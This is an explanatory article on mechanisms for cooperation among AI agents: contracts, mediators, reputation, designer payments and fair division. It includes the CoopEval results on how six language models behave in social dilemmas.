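### Agreeing on payments

A contract lets agents change their payoffs by agreeing to pay each other. For example, two agents could sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays 1.5 to the other.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. The earlier fine of 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator removed greed but left fear, because the exploited cooperator still got 0. Here the exploited agent receives 1.5 as compensation, and an agent that defects on a defector must also pay. Any payment above 1 would be enough. Both agents should therefore cooperate, in which case neither pays.

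Each agent would get 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so both have reason to sign. Ronald Coase made the general argument for such bargains in 1960. If one party's action harms another more than it benefits the first, the second can pay the first to refrain, at a price that leaves both better off.

### What the mechanisms guarantee

CoopEval's Theorem 1 covers all four mechanisms and applies to any game in which a finite number of players each choose once, at the same time. If some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than a Nash equilibrium of the game does, adding any one of the mechanisms lets the players get those higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and higher-order reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough.

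The proof uses the logic of Grim Trigger throughout. All players follow the better plan, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the old equilibrium.

1. Under repetition, one departure ends cooperation among those players for good.
2. Under reputation, a player that departs becomes "bad", and later partners play the old equilibrium against it.
3. The mediator carries out the plan if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for those who did.
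4. The contract entitles every player that does its part to collect a sum from each of the others. The sum is larger than anything a player could gain by departing. When all do their part, these payments cancel out.

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that game theorists already knew the separate arguments. The theorem's contribution is to put the mechanisms on the same footing, so differences between them in practice need another explanation.

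The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else defects in every round, an agent can only lose by cooperating. If the other agent won't delegate or sign, delegating or signing alone achieves nothing. So universal defection remains an equilibrium in the dilemmas Tewolde and colleagues study. A cooperative equilibrium also exists under these mechanisms, but the agents may still fail to reach it.

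These mechanisms differ in how much trust they require. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks its partner will either follow the cooperative plan or always defect. The table shows how likely the partner must be to follow the plan for the agent to do better by following it too.

| Mechanism | Chance that the partner follows the plan |
|---|---|
| Grim Trigger, δ = 0.6 | above 67% |
| Grim Trigger, δ = 0.8 | above 25% |
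| Mediator | anything above zero |
| Contract that both have signed | irrelevant |

Under repetition, the agents are in a kind of Stag Hunt, and cooperating is worthwhile for an agent only if the chance that its partner will cooperate too is at least (1 − δ)/δ. An agent that trusts the wrong partner loses 1 in the first round. With a mediator, it loses nothing, and with a signed contract, it doesn't need to predict what its partner will do.

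### Six language models under the same rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested how agents use the mechanisms by having six language models play four dilemmas, first without a mechanism and then under each one. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. They left the games' names out of the prompts and labelled the actions neutrally to make it harder for models to recall textbook answers.

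Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the models played a small Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers can undercut each other from a price of $5 down to $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who already holds $1. The partner's business turns every dollar into four, and the partner decides whether to share the result equally.

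Under repetition and reputation, the models saw what had happened in up to three previous rounds, and the chance of another round was 0.8. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own recent games, and the other also showed the recent games of the partner's past partners, and so on. With mediators and contracts, each player first made a proposal. All players then voted for the proposals they approved of, and only the winning proposal was available in the game.

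The researchers ran each combination of models three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column is the researchers' average, and the other columns are the payoffs they report for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
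|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, earlier partners too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the score is slightly above zero mainly because GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

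Contracts had the highest average score but did not do best in every game. Repetition, mediators and contracts did about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game, where repetition and mediators scored below one half.

The games in which cooperation is hardest to sustain in theory were not always the hardest for the models. Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round (δ) is at least 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. Yet under repetition the models did far better in the trust game than in the Traveler's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, which gave their partners nothing to reciprocate. In the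 public goods game, part of the reason may be that each player needs to trust two others. At δ = 0.8, following Grim Trigger is worthwhile only if the chance that both others will follow it exceeds 25 percent. If they decide independently and are equally likely to follow it, each must be more than 50 percent likely to do so.

How well mediators and contracts work depends on the quality of the proposals. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least weakly dominant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent would have done the same for cooperating. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

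Mediators worked less well than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still picked an action at random, giving unpredictability as its reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points, while the other models averaged between 1.75 and 2.08.

The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models gave for their decisions. When models cooperated under the mechanisms, the reasons they gave most often were their own payoff and what would be an equilibrium. These explanations may not reveal what produced the decisions, but they suggest that the models did not need a moral motive to cooperate.

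### Why reputation did poorly

Tewolde attributes the weakness of reputation to its low "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to work out what its partner's past behavior predicts and how future partners will interpret its own response.

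Several findings fit this explanation. Models expressed uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of their reasoning under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. Showing them more of the past lowered cooperation, even though higher-order records should help in theory. Cooperation also fell when another round was more likely, which in theory strengthens the incentive to cooperate.

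The models were also bad at rewarding good conduct. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time on partners that had defected in the last round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent would then do better by returning under a new name than by earning a good record. Software can take a new name very easily, so a reputation system for AI agents would need a way to verify identities.

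Difficulty in reading records can't be the whole explanation. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a Stag Hunt in which a joint hunt was worth 5 points. The models averaged 4.96 with simple records and 4.89 with extended ones, compared with 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. The same kind of record therefore worked very well when cooperation was already an equilibrium and agents needed only reassurance that their partners would cooperate. It failed mostly where an agent could profit from free-riding on a partner it would probably not meet again. There, a few defectors can undermine cooperation across the group, because their victims retaliate against others or stop cooperating.

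The design also put reputation at a disadvantage. The proof for higher-order records requires an unlimited history, but the models saw only three rounds. They also had no guidance on how to interpret a defection and no chance to agree on a norm such as standing. By contrast, they could discuss mediators and contracts through proposals and votes. Tewolde warns that other designs could produce a different ranking, since the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. With only three runs per combination, the results for individual pairings are also uncertain, and the averages over many pairings are more reliable.

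### What happens when the better earners multiply

Selection eliminates unconditional cooperators from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors always earn 1 more. Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to their results to check whether the mechanisms change this. Each model started with an equal share of a simulated population, and models that earned more than average became more common over 1,000 steps.

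| Mechanism | Average score with equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation, whereas with a mechanism it mostly removed the models that cooperated badly. The Grim Trigger example shows why this can happen. At δ = 0.8, agents that use Grim Trigger earn more than constant defectors once they exceed a quarter of the population. Below that share they would die out, so the outcome depends on the starting population.

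The researchers could not run this analysis for reputation, because it requires a payoff for every fixed pairing and partners under reputation keep changing. The simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so no model could adapt or develop a new way to exploit the others, and no other model could enter. The result shows that cooperation is advantageous against these models, but not that it would survive against an agent trained specifically to beat the mechanism.

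The gains can be uneven even when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points before selection, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Qwen's advantage depended on its partners. In one simulation of this game, Qwen began with the second-highest payoff of the six models and ended with the second-lowest.

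### Who proposes the contract

Researchers have also given contracts to reinforcement learners. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract before the game, and the contract takes effect only if the others accept it. The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma has the standard payoffs with 3 subtracted from each, and the same payment of 1.5 solves it. The experiments had groups of two, four and eight agents. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in one-shot games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

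With a single proposer, the guarantee is stronger than in CoopEval's theorem. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible total, so universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. With two agents, this is because the second agent alone decides whether the contract takes effect, so it will accept any offer that gives it more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. The proposer knows this and has no reason to settle for an outcome with a lower total.

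The proposer also has no reason to share the gain. It can add a signing fee of 0.99 to the contract. Since the fee is the same whatever the agents do in the game, both still cooperate, but the proposer ends up with 2.99 and its partner with 1.01. Two agents that cooperate in this way have escaped the conflict trap, and almost the entire benefit goes to the one that wrote the terms. Choosing the proposer by a coin toss would give each agent an average of 2, although the result of any single game would still be lopsided. A platform could instead offer everyone the same standard contract. (A later section discusses what would make a division fair.)

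Letting several agents propose contracts breaks the guarantee, though it might seem fairer. CoopEval avoids some of the difficulty by having the players vote for one proposal. Without a vote, agents choosing among many similar proposals might each accept a different one.

### Promises that need no acceptance

Agents could also promise each other payments without signing a contract. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies binding promises that players make independently and simultaneously before a game. These promises can fail to produce an efficient outcome even when everyone knows the payoffs and promising costs nothing, conditions under which one might expect Coase's argument to apply.

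Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes weakly dominant, and the two payments cancel out when both contribute.

But the row player can do better with a different promise. Suppose the column player still promises 2, while the row player offers 1.1 for every contribution, whichever of the two makes it. The payoffs become:

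| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player has made contributing unattractive to itself and barely worthwhile for its partner. The column player contributes, the row player doesn't, and the row player gets 2.9 instead of 2. Since the column player has the same opportunity, the efficient promises are not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient. Each player uses promises to improve its own payoff, which may not lead to the best result for both.

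The failure depends on the payoffs. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that wants to defect on a cooperating partner has to pay that partner slightly more than 1, which leaves it with just under 2. That is no better than mutual cooperation, so the efficient promises can hold. According to Jackson and Wilkie, promises also work better with three or more players.

Promises are most useful when agents fail to cooperate only because they doubt that the others will. In the Stag Hunt, one hunter can promise to pay the other 3.1 if the second hunts stag while the first hunts hare. The second hunter then prefers stag whatever the first does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the first hunts stag and 3.1 instead of 3 if the first hunts hare. Knowing this, the first hunter also chooses stag. The promise insures the second hunter against hunting stag alone, and the first hunter never has to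 pay.

Agents that can profit from each other need a way to reject a bad promise. Tewolde and colleagues note that later researchers therefore require players to accept a contract before it takes effect, or let them build up their promises in small steps.

### Enforcement and the means to pay

Repetition needs no outside authority because the agents themselves punish a defector by withdrawing cooperation, so it is useful where no court or platform has power over both parties. Reputation needs someone to keep accurate records, and a false report can turn a whole population against an innocent agent. A mediator has to be trustworthy because an agent that delegates gives up control of its move. A mediator that secretly favoured one side could cooperate on behalf of one agent, which would get 0, and defect on behalf of the other, which would get 3.

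Of these mechanisms, contracts require the most from an enforcer. CoopEval and the 2022 work on formal contracts both assume that agents can't break a contract. Jackson and Wilkie mention courts, reputation and bonds held by a third party as possible ways to enforce one. For two AI agents, a platform could collect a deposit of 1.5 from each before they play. If one agent defects, the platform would give that agent's deposit to the other.

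The platform still has to find out who defected. Suppose it detects a defection with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability *f*. Cooperating is the better choice only if 1.5 × (*d* − *f*) is greater than 1. The contract works if the platform detects 80 percent of defections and accuses 5 percent of cooperators. If it accuses 20 percent of cooperators instead, the contract fails, and the payment would have to exceed 1.67 to restore the incentive. A larger payment also increases the losses of wrongly accused cooperators, so some agents may refuse to sign.

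Contracts are also costly to write and enforce, as Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025) point out about business contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation raises the total payoff by 2 per game, so a contract that costs more than that per game isn't worth having. Reusing a standard contract for thousands of games would spread the cost. An enforcer also has to decide which agreements to uphold, since two sellers could use the same kind of contract to keep prices high.

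Some payoffs can't be transferred. A firm's purchasing agent can usually pay in money, but an agent that its owner rewards only for completed tasks has no reason to care about a fine. Tewolde and colleagues mention people who are attached to an object that is worth less to whoever receives it as compensation. Losing value in the transfer weakens the compensation more than the deterrent. An agent that loses 1.5 by defecting still prefers to cooperate even if its partner gets no value from the payment, but an exploited partner then ends up with 0. The agent that pays must therefore value what it gives up and have enough of it to cover the payment.

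When agents can't pay each other, a mediator that can act on their behalf can still make cooperation stable, even if they interact only once. Agents that can read each other's code or know how similar they are have further options, which belong in the discussion of commitment.

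## Incentives set by a designer or by peers

Contracts and promises redistribute payoff among the agents, whereas a designer outside the game can add payoff or take it away. Steering, in the strict sense, means that the designer adds payments, penalties or information while the agents keep learning by their own rules. The designer could be a platform operator, a regulator or a program that either of them runs.

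### Promises, bonuses and fines

In the Stag Hunt, a designer can promise 3.1 points to any agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. Like the same promise from one hunter to the other, this makes hunting stag the dominant strategy and requires no transfer once both agents hunt stag. The designer could then withdraw the promise, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium without it.

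The designer does pay while the agents are learning. The table shows how much it pays when two gradient learners start out always hunting hare. Their learning rate is set so that a slope of 1 would move an agent from never hunting stag to always hunting it in 1,000 rounds.

| Promise to a lone stag hunter | Rounds until both always hunt stag | Total paid to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | about 2,560 | about 1,130 |
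| 4 | 1,000 | about 670 |
| 5 | about 690 | about 570 |

The smallest promise costs the most, because at first it makes stag only slightly better than hare, so the agents take longer to switch.

A designer that rewards cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma must do so in every round. An agent gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator, so each agent needs a bonus of more than 1 point to cooperate. The bonuses total more than 2 points per round, but the two agents together gain only 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The designer therefore needs a reason beyond the agents' gains to want them to cooperate.

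A fine of more than 1 for defecting changes the agents' choices in the same way, and if it works, the designer collects it only from agents that are still exploring. But the designer needs power over the agents to fine them, whereas they accept a bonus willingly.

The contrast between the two games holds generally. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz observed in 2004 that a designer who can make payments but not collect them can end up paying nothing only if the desired outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

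### The no-regret theorem

The figures in the table depend on a particular learning rule. A more general approach is to assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the others do. With typical methods, total regret grows no faster than the square root of *T*, so it is on the order of 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

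An agent can have no regret and still do badly. Two agents that always hunt hare have no regret, because hunting stag would have earned each of them 0 against the same partner. Regret also doesn't account for how others might have responded to a different action, so an agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma to keep a tit-for-tat partner cooperating has a regret of 1 per round.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, prove that a designer can steer any group of no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium with payments that shrink to zero on average. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The designer knows the payoffs, sees every move, knows an upper limit on the agents' regret and has picked a target equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. In each round, it pays every agent as follows,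 where α is a small number:

1. An agent that departs from its part in the target gets nothing.
2. If all agents play their parts, each gets α.
3. An agent that plays its part while someone else departs gets 1 + α.

Each agent now does better by at least α if it plays its part, whatever the others do. If the others play their parts, its own part was already a best reply, and the payment adds α. If someone else departs, playing its part could lower the agent's payoff by up to 1, and the larger payment covers that loss. Each time an agent departs, its regret therefore grows by at least α, so an agent with total regret *R* can have departed at most *R*/α times.

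The designer pays α in every round, plus 1 to each loyal agent whenever another departs. A smaller α lowers the regular payment but allows more departures. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting α in proportion to the square root of the average regret. Over *T* rounds, the average payment and the share of departures then both shrink at least as fast as *T* to the power −1/4, so halving the guaranteed limit on either one takes sixteen times as many rounds. For two agents whose regret is at most the square root of *T*, the theorem guarantees an average payment below 0.18 after a million rounds and below 0.06 after 100 million, even in the worst case. In most of their tests on larger games, a standard learning method reached the target exactly in a finite number of rounds.

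Although the average payment shrinks to zero, no fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret learner. The proof uses agents that return to a bad equilibrium whenever the current payments allow it. When the payments rule that equilibrium out, the agents choose an outcome for which the designer must pay more than half a point. A fixed budget covers only a limited number of such rounds, and the regret from them is too small in the long run to stop the agents from counting as no-regret learners. The gradient learners in the table needed only a finite sum because they don't behave this way.

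The payments also have to be large enough, which can be a problem in games with several stages. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hunter chooses between stag and hare without knowing whether it is alone or in a group of *n*, and it is usually alone. If the designer rewarded hunters for choosing stag when alone, it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. It can safely pay only when a hunter starts a group hunt and the next one chooses hare. With many hunters, this rarely happens to any one of them, so the promised payment has to grow in proportion to *n*. So if the designer sees only what actually happened, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for all games. Zhang and colleagues instead let the largest payment grow with the number of rounds, while the average payment still shrinks to zero.

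Payments alone cannot steer agents to every equilibrium in which they randomize, so the designer may also have to give advice. In the game of Chicken, the designer could tell each driver what to do, as a traffic light does, and pay those who obey. The average payment again falls toward zero, because following the advice is already an equilibrium.

### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

A designer often won't know what the agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed how the designer could find out. Simply raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it can mislead the designer, because a no-regret learner is still reacting to earlier payments.

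Their method instead has the agent and the designer compete. The agent tries to raise its payoff plus the payment, and the designer adjusts the payments to make that total as low as it can. The payments settle where they exactly offset the agent's preferences. For example, if an agent's partner hunts hare, stag is worth 3 less to the agent than hare, so the designer would end up offering 3 more for stag. With several agents, the designer uses signals to separate their learning problems and study them one at a time.

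Once the designer has learned the payoffs, it can steer the agents, and it may keep paying them indefinitely if the result is worth it. For example, a designer that values mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at well over 2 points per round would keep paying the bonuses. Given enough rounds, the designer's average result gets arbitrarily close to the best it could have achieved if it had known the payoffs from the start.

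*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages, where the designer sees only how each play went. The designer learns the payoffs, computes its preferred equilibrium and steers the players toward it, all during the same run of play. Average payments still vanish as the number of rounds *T* grows, but the guaranteed limit on them shrinks only about as fast as *T* to the power −1/8, so halving it takes roughly 256 times as many rounds.

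Both methods assume that an agent has no regret within each signal, which it can achieve by learning separately for each one. Both also need many rounds of play, because any method that learns all the payoffs needs a number of rounds that grows almost in proportion to the number of possible combinations of actions. Each added agent multiplies the number of combinations, so the designer of a large system would have to rely on some simpler structure in the payoffs.

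*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) explores how a designer that takes part in the game could try to steer agents through its own moves instead of payments. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues point to strong impossibility results for this approach. Without payments, the designer generally can't work out an agent's payoffs unless it knows how the agent learns.

### Agents that reward and punish each other

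Agents can also set incentives for one another without a central designer. In 2020, Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed learning to incentivize other learning agents (LIO), in which each agent learns both its own policy and a rule for rewarding other agents' actions. It adjusts this rule according to how the rewards change what the others learn. LIO is a form of opponent shaping in which the shaper can also reward other agents directly.

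*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such methods can fail when the scale of the rewards changes. In an earlier method called MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a token must be worth at least 1 to support cooperation. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10.

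Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' rewards. When one agent defects on a cooperator, the exchange goes like this:

1. The defector's reward of 3 is at least as good as it expected, so it sends this number to its partner.
2. The partner subtracts 3 from its own recent average, which is 0 if the defector has exploited it for some time, and sends back −3.
3. The defector adds −3 to its reward and the partner subtracts −3 from its own, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the partner from a reward of 3.

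The exchange swaps the temptation and sucker payoffs and leaves the others unchanged:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, and it stays dominant if all payoffs grow or shrink together. Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in a Harvest game with twelve, with 20 runs each. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. When the scale of rewards changed during training, cooperation dipped only briefly under DRIVE but fell in nearly every case under MATE, sometimes below that of selfish learners. LIO withstood the changes only in the four-agent Coin Game.

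The changes in these tests affected all agents equally. If only one owner's agent measured its rewards in units ten times as large, comparing rewards would make little sense. DRIVE also relies on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false ones could impose unjustified penalties. If the adjusted rewards are only training signals, not payments, a defector could also send its reward as required but ignore the reply in its own training. It would still earn 3, while its partner, which actually earns 0, would keep learning that cooperating with a defector is worth 3.

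A larger community can punish defectors together, but its members need to know what the others consider wrong and have a reason to punish even when doing so lowers their own reward. In a method that Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues published in 2023, every sanction is public. Each agent trains a classifier on these sanctions to predict whether the group would approve of a behaviour, and it earns an extra reward for punishing what the group punishes. Shared norms emerged in their simulations and, under some conditions, helped the group. But because the extra reward depends on agreement with the group, the method could also entrench a useless or harmful norm.

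### Steering with information

A designer that can neither pay nor punish agents may still be able to decide what they see, which economists call information design. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) trained a manager program to do this for 20 copies of Llama 3 70B, an older language model. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a random network for 20 steps. At each step, the manager chose what to tell each agent about past behaviour, and it learned from the group's total payoff. The table compares the manager with fixed rules, using averages over ten runs.

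| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the manager chose | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's cooperation rate | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the partner's overall cooperation rate | 11% | 4% |

Showing agents each partner's long-run record nearly eliminated cooperation, probably because it made them less forgiving. CoopEval also found that models cooperated less when they saw more of the past. In separate tests of single decisions, the model always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but never did when the prompt added that both it and its neighbours rarely cooperated.

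The manager succeeds partly by hiding agents' poor records. This did little harm here because all the agents were copies of one model. But in a mixed population, an agent that can't see its partner's record of defecting is easier to exploit.

### Bots placed in a population

The designer can also put its own agents into the population. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, *PNAS*, March 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model and simulations. Ordinary members of a network either cooperate or defect, and they tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Bots occupy random places in the network and never change their strategy. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing. Bots that resemble tit-for-tat cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors.

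Fu and colleagues calculate how many bots a group needs for cooperators to outnumber defectors among its ordinary members in the long run. When each member has four neighbours and the payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, their formulas show that bots must fill one third of all places if they play tit-for-tat and two thirds if they are neutral. In their main simulation, cooperators gave up less relative to the benefit they provided, and the thresholds were only about 5 and 17 percent.

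Cooperation in that simulation peaked when bots filled 40 to 50 percent of the places. The researchers' approximate formula puts the share of cooperators among ordinary members at 42 percent without bots, about 56 percent with the best number of neutral bots and about 78 percent with the best number of tit-for-tat bots. Even neutral bots help, because they separate some cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. But too many bots separate cooperators from each other as well, and leave fewer defectors with a cooperative neighbour to copy.

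The study did not test people, and its analysis assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom members copy. Filling 40 percent of a network with bots would be expensive, and the researchers leave the trade-off between cost and cooperation for future work.

### Taxes and markets for AI agents

A designer can also try to set the rules for a whole economy. An early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020. In a small simulated world, workers learned to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner learned to set income-tax rates. The planner's goal combined productivity with equality. The workers also learned ways to reduce their taxes, so the planner had to choose rates that still worked after the workers adapted.

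*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents would trade with each other for their users. One proposal is to give each user's agent the same amount of a special currency and then auction scarce goods, so that a rich user can't outbid a poor one just by having more money. If two assistants want the same holiday flat, the one whose user cares less could give way in return for a payment, then spend it on something that matters more to its user.

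Agents with equal budgets could still differ in bargaining skill. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and this advantage could add up over thousands of quick negotiations. The budgets would also become unequal if users could buy more of the currency with ordinary money.

A second proposal is a "mission economy", in which the market's incentives direct agents toward a shared goal, such as solving a scientific problem. Someone would have to choose the mission and measure each agent's contribution to it, which raises the credit assignment problem again.

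Tomašev and colleagues also want to limit how easily trouble in an agent market could spread to the wider economy. They compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency could be a partial barrier. However, no single actor controls how closely the two economies are connected, so building such a barrier is itself a collective-action problem.

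### The designer's motives and the agents' replies

The no-regret theorem applies to any target equilibrium, including one that is bad for the agents. A designer that wanted to stop two agents from hunting stag together could promise 1.1 points to either one for hunting hare while its partner hunts stag. Hare would become dominant, both agents would end up hunting it, and the designer would then pay nothing. To move them from hare to stag, the designer would have to promise more than 3 points, because an agent gives up more by hunting stag alone than by hunting hare alone. A buyer facing two sellers, or a firm facing a group of rivals, might well prefer to prevent cooperation. Even a well-meaning designer has to decide which outcome counts as best for the group.

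Agents that plan ahead may also exploit the incentives. If a designer promises 6 points to a lone stag hunter to speed up learning, two patient agents could take turns hunting stag alone and average 4.5 points each, compared with 4 for hunting together. Taking turns earns more than hunting together once the promise exceeds 5, which limits how far the designer can raise it to speed up learning. No-regret learners would not take turns, because each would gain in the short run by hunting stag in every round.

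A designer that has to learn the payoffs is easier to fool than one that already knows them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus of 1.1 is enough, but agents could refuse to cooperate until it reached 2.1, as if cooperating lowered their payoff by 2. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a designer facing a forward-looking agent that has private information and whose rewards the designer can't see. The designer has to choose its rules so that the agent has no reason to misreport now to get better terms later.

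Finally, agents may be able to leave a platform that fines defectors. An agent that moves to a platform without fines will meet other defectors and earn 1 instead of 2, so it has reason to stay. But if it can escape the fine and still deal with the first platform's members, it can earn 3 by defecting on them. The platform therefore has to fine anyone who defects on its members, including outsiders. It also has to avoid fining cooperators by mistake. If the fine is 4 and a cooperator is wrongly fined in 30 percent of rounds, it will average only 0.8, less than the 1 it would earn among defectors elsewhere.

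## What makes a cooperative outcome fair

Many outcomes may be better for every agent than a conflict trap, but the agents will rank them differently. Suppose the agents of two firms bargain over 100 hours of computing time, which neither firm can use without the other's consent. The first firm has enough work for all 100 hours, and the second has enough for only 50. Each hour is worth 1 to the firm that uses it. On a graph of the two payoffs, the feasible outcomes fill the area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 50), (50, 50) and (100, 0). Without a deal, both firms get 0.

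Efficiency rules out wasted hours, but it allows every split from 50–50 to 100–0.

### Rules for dividing a gain

The table applies five rules to this example. The last two columns each change one fact. In the second-to-last column, the first firm could get 40 hours elsewhere if the talks failed. In the last column, the second firm's agent reports every payoff in units ten times as large.

| Rule | Deal it selects | Hours for each firm | With an outside option of 40 | With inflated units |
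|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Highest sum of payoffs | 50–50 to 100–0 | 50–50 to 100–0 | 50–50 |
| Worst-off payoff | Highest minimum payoff | 50–50 | 50–50 | 91–9 |
| Worst-off gain | Highest minimum gain over no deal | 50–50 | 70–30 | 91–9 |
| Nash product | Highest product of gains over no deal | 50–50 | 70–30 | 50–50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Same fraction of each firm's largest possible gain | 67–33 | 73–27 | 67–33 |

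The total-welfare rule counts each unit of payoff equally, whoever receives it, so a 50–50 split and a 100–0 split score the same. Under the worst-off rules, only the agent with the least matters. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) distinguishes raising the lowest payoff from equalising how much each side gains compared with having no deal. The two give different results when one side has an outside option.

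The first three rules compare payoffs between agents, so they need a common unit, as the summed rewards discussed earlier do. If the second firm's agent exaggerates its payoffs, it gains under total welfare but loses most of its hours under the worst-off rules, because the exaggerated payoffs already make it look well off.

The Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950, avoids the comparison by using percentages. Moving an hour from one firm to the other raises the product only if it increases one firm's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. Changing an agent's units doesn't affect these percentages. But the Nash rule can give an agent less because it is averse to risk. If two agents divide $100, and one values money in proportion to the amount while the other values it by its square root, which makes it averse to risk, the second gets only $33.

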